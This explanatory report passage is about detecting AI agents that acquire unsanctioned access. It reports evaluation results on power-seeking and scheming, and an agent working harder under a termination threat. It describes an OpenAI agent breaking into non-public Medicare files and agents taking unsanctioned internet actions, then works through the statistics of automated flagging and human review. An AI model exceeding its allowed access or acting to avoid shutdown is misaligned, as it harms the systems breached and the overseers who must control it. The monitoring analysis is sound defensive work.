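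Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 0, but it gave up early on hard tasks and finished at most 43% of them. Across all seven models combined, 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns were flagged, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An agent that keeps trying has more reason to look for extra access and more opportunities to do something a judge will flag.

Half of the conditions included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. With the threat alone, there were 7 flags in 700 tasks, compared with 14 in the condition with no added pressure, a difference that could easily be chance. But under the threat, Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier failures much more often and openly gave the threshold as its reason. By Ward and colleagues' test, this is good evidence that avoiding termination was an instrumental goal. It is weak evidence of power-seeking, though,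 because Opus never raised its privileges or concealed what it did.

Developers also publish test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. An outside evaluator assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and *in-context scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a goal at odds with what the developer or user wants. The July 2026 entry in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists these three and a comparison with earlier models. All three are acts, and a model could avoid all of them while openly collecting permissions.

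| Test | What it scores | Would it notice the Holder? |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | acts | only if annotators had labelled taking the key as a gain in power |
| InstrumentalEval | statements | only if the assistant proposed or endorsed taking it |
| PropensityBench | acts | only if the key was the tool that the test designers marked as harmful |
| SysAdmin | acts beyond what the task needs | yes, unless the judge thought taking the key was standard practice |
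| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | acts | only if the assistant hid what it was doing or used the key for sabotage |

An office that wants to know about Holders therefore needs its own permission records as well as these tests.

### Two cases from 2026

The OpenAI agent from the first section, which got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, needed only published information for its research. It used more than it needed when it opened files that were not public, and it could reach even more through its access to other government systems.

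The agent's motive is less clear. An agent with that assignment would look for files about healthcare statistics, so the assignment alone could explain the intrusion, just as the coffee task explains the robot's resistance to shutdown. One could test this by running a copy of the agent in a simulated network and giving it the same figures at the start. If the copy then left the closed systems alone, the original agent had broken in to get the data. Whatever the result, the Australian government would have suffered the same breach, and OpenAI would still need to limit what such an agent can reach.

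The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 test runs in 2026, so at least 103 runs contained none. If the agents had the same connection in every run, their capacity was constant and only their use of it varied. Someone who had watched ten of the runs without such actions could have concluded that the agents were incapable of them. The count also doesn't show whether the agents used their access for their task, for something else or by mistake.

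### Screening many sessions

An operator can't investigate every session of a popular assistant this way, so it needs an automatic flag to select the ones worth checking. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions contain unsanctioned acquisition of access, and that a flag catches 90% of these and wrongly marks 2% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Although the flag is quite accurate on any single session, only about 4% of its alarms are correct, because sessions without unsanctioned acquisition outnumber those with it by 999 to 1.

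The table compares it with two other flags.

| Share of real cases caught | Share of other sessions wrongly marked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 90 | 400 | 18% | 10 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |

An operator usually gets from the first row to something like the third by raising the threshold, which saves reviewers' time but misses four times as many cases. To catch 90 cases with half of its alarms correct, the flag could wrongly mark only about 0.09% of innocent sessions.

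SysAdmin's judge did much better in its own test, where people confirmed 40 of its 51 flags, or 78%. Confirmed cases made up 1.4% of the tasks in that test, 14 times the share in this example. The judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 innocent tasks, or 0.4%. At that rate, it would raise about 398 false alarms in this example, so even if it caught all 100 real cases, only 20% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags is likely to be lower in ordinary use than in a test, because real cases are rarer.

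The number of cases that judge missed is also uncertain. The reviewers read a sample of the tasks it had passed, agreed with it on every one, and assumed it was right about the rest. If it was wrong about just 1% of the 2,749 tasks it passed, it missed about 27 cases, and its catch rate was about 60% instead of 100%. In a separate check, Azarm and colleagues told a model outright to acquire privileges and ignore orders to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, but such blatant cases are the easiest to catch.

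Flags alone are a poor way to estimate how common the problem is. In the first row, 2.088% of sessions are flagged. Subtracting the 2% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.88, the difference between the flagging rates for real cases and harmless sessions, gives the correct answer of 1 case in 1,000. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 2.1%, the same number of flags would be consistent with no cases at all, and an operator would rarely know that rate so exactly.

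A flag that is right 4% of the time can still be useful. Reviewers would have to read about 23 alarms for each real case. At ten minutes each, that is just under four hours, which is worthwhile if the company could otherwise lose its records. The whole batch would take about 350 hours. The threshold should therefore depend on the stakes. It should be low for access to records and funds, and higher for access that can do little damage or that the office can easily withdraw.

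A second automatic check can reduce the load. Suppose it compares the access the agent needed in each flagged session with the access the agent had, and that it keeps 90% of the real cases and drops 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two language models that read the same transcript will often be wrong about the same sessions, so the second check should use the permission records.

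Until a person has reviewed an alarm, the office should respond only in ways it can undo, such as suspending the key for an hour, because an automatic accusation would be wrong 24 times out of 25. The reviewer needs the three lists, the record of who granted the access, and the power to withdraw it. The review will show whether the agent took access it shouldn't have. To find out why, someone has to rerun the session in a copy of the system and remove the possible reasons one at a time, which is practical for 90 cases but not for 2,000.

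Reviewers should also check some sessions that weren't flagged. In the example, about 97,900 sessions have no flag and 10 of them are real cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Operators can learn more about what they miss by planting test sessions in which an agent quietly takes access it doesn't need, and counting how many get flagged.
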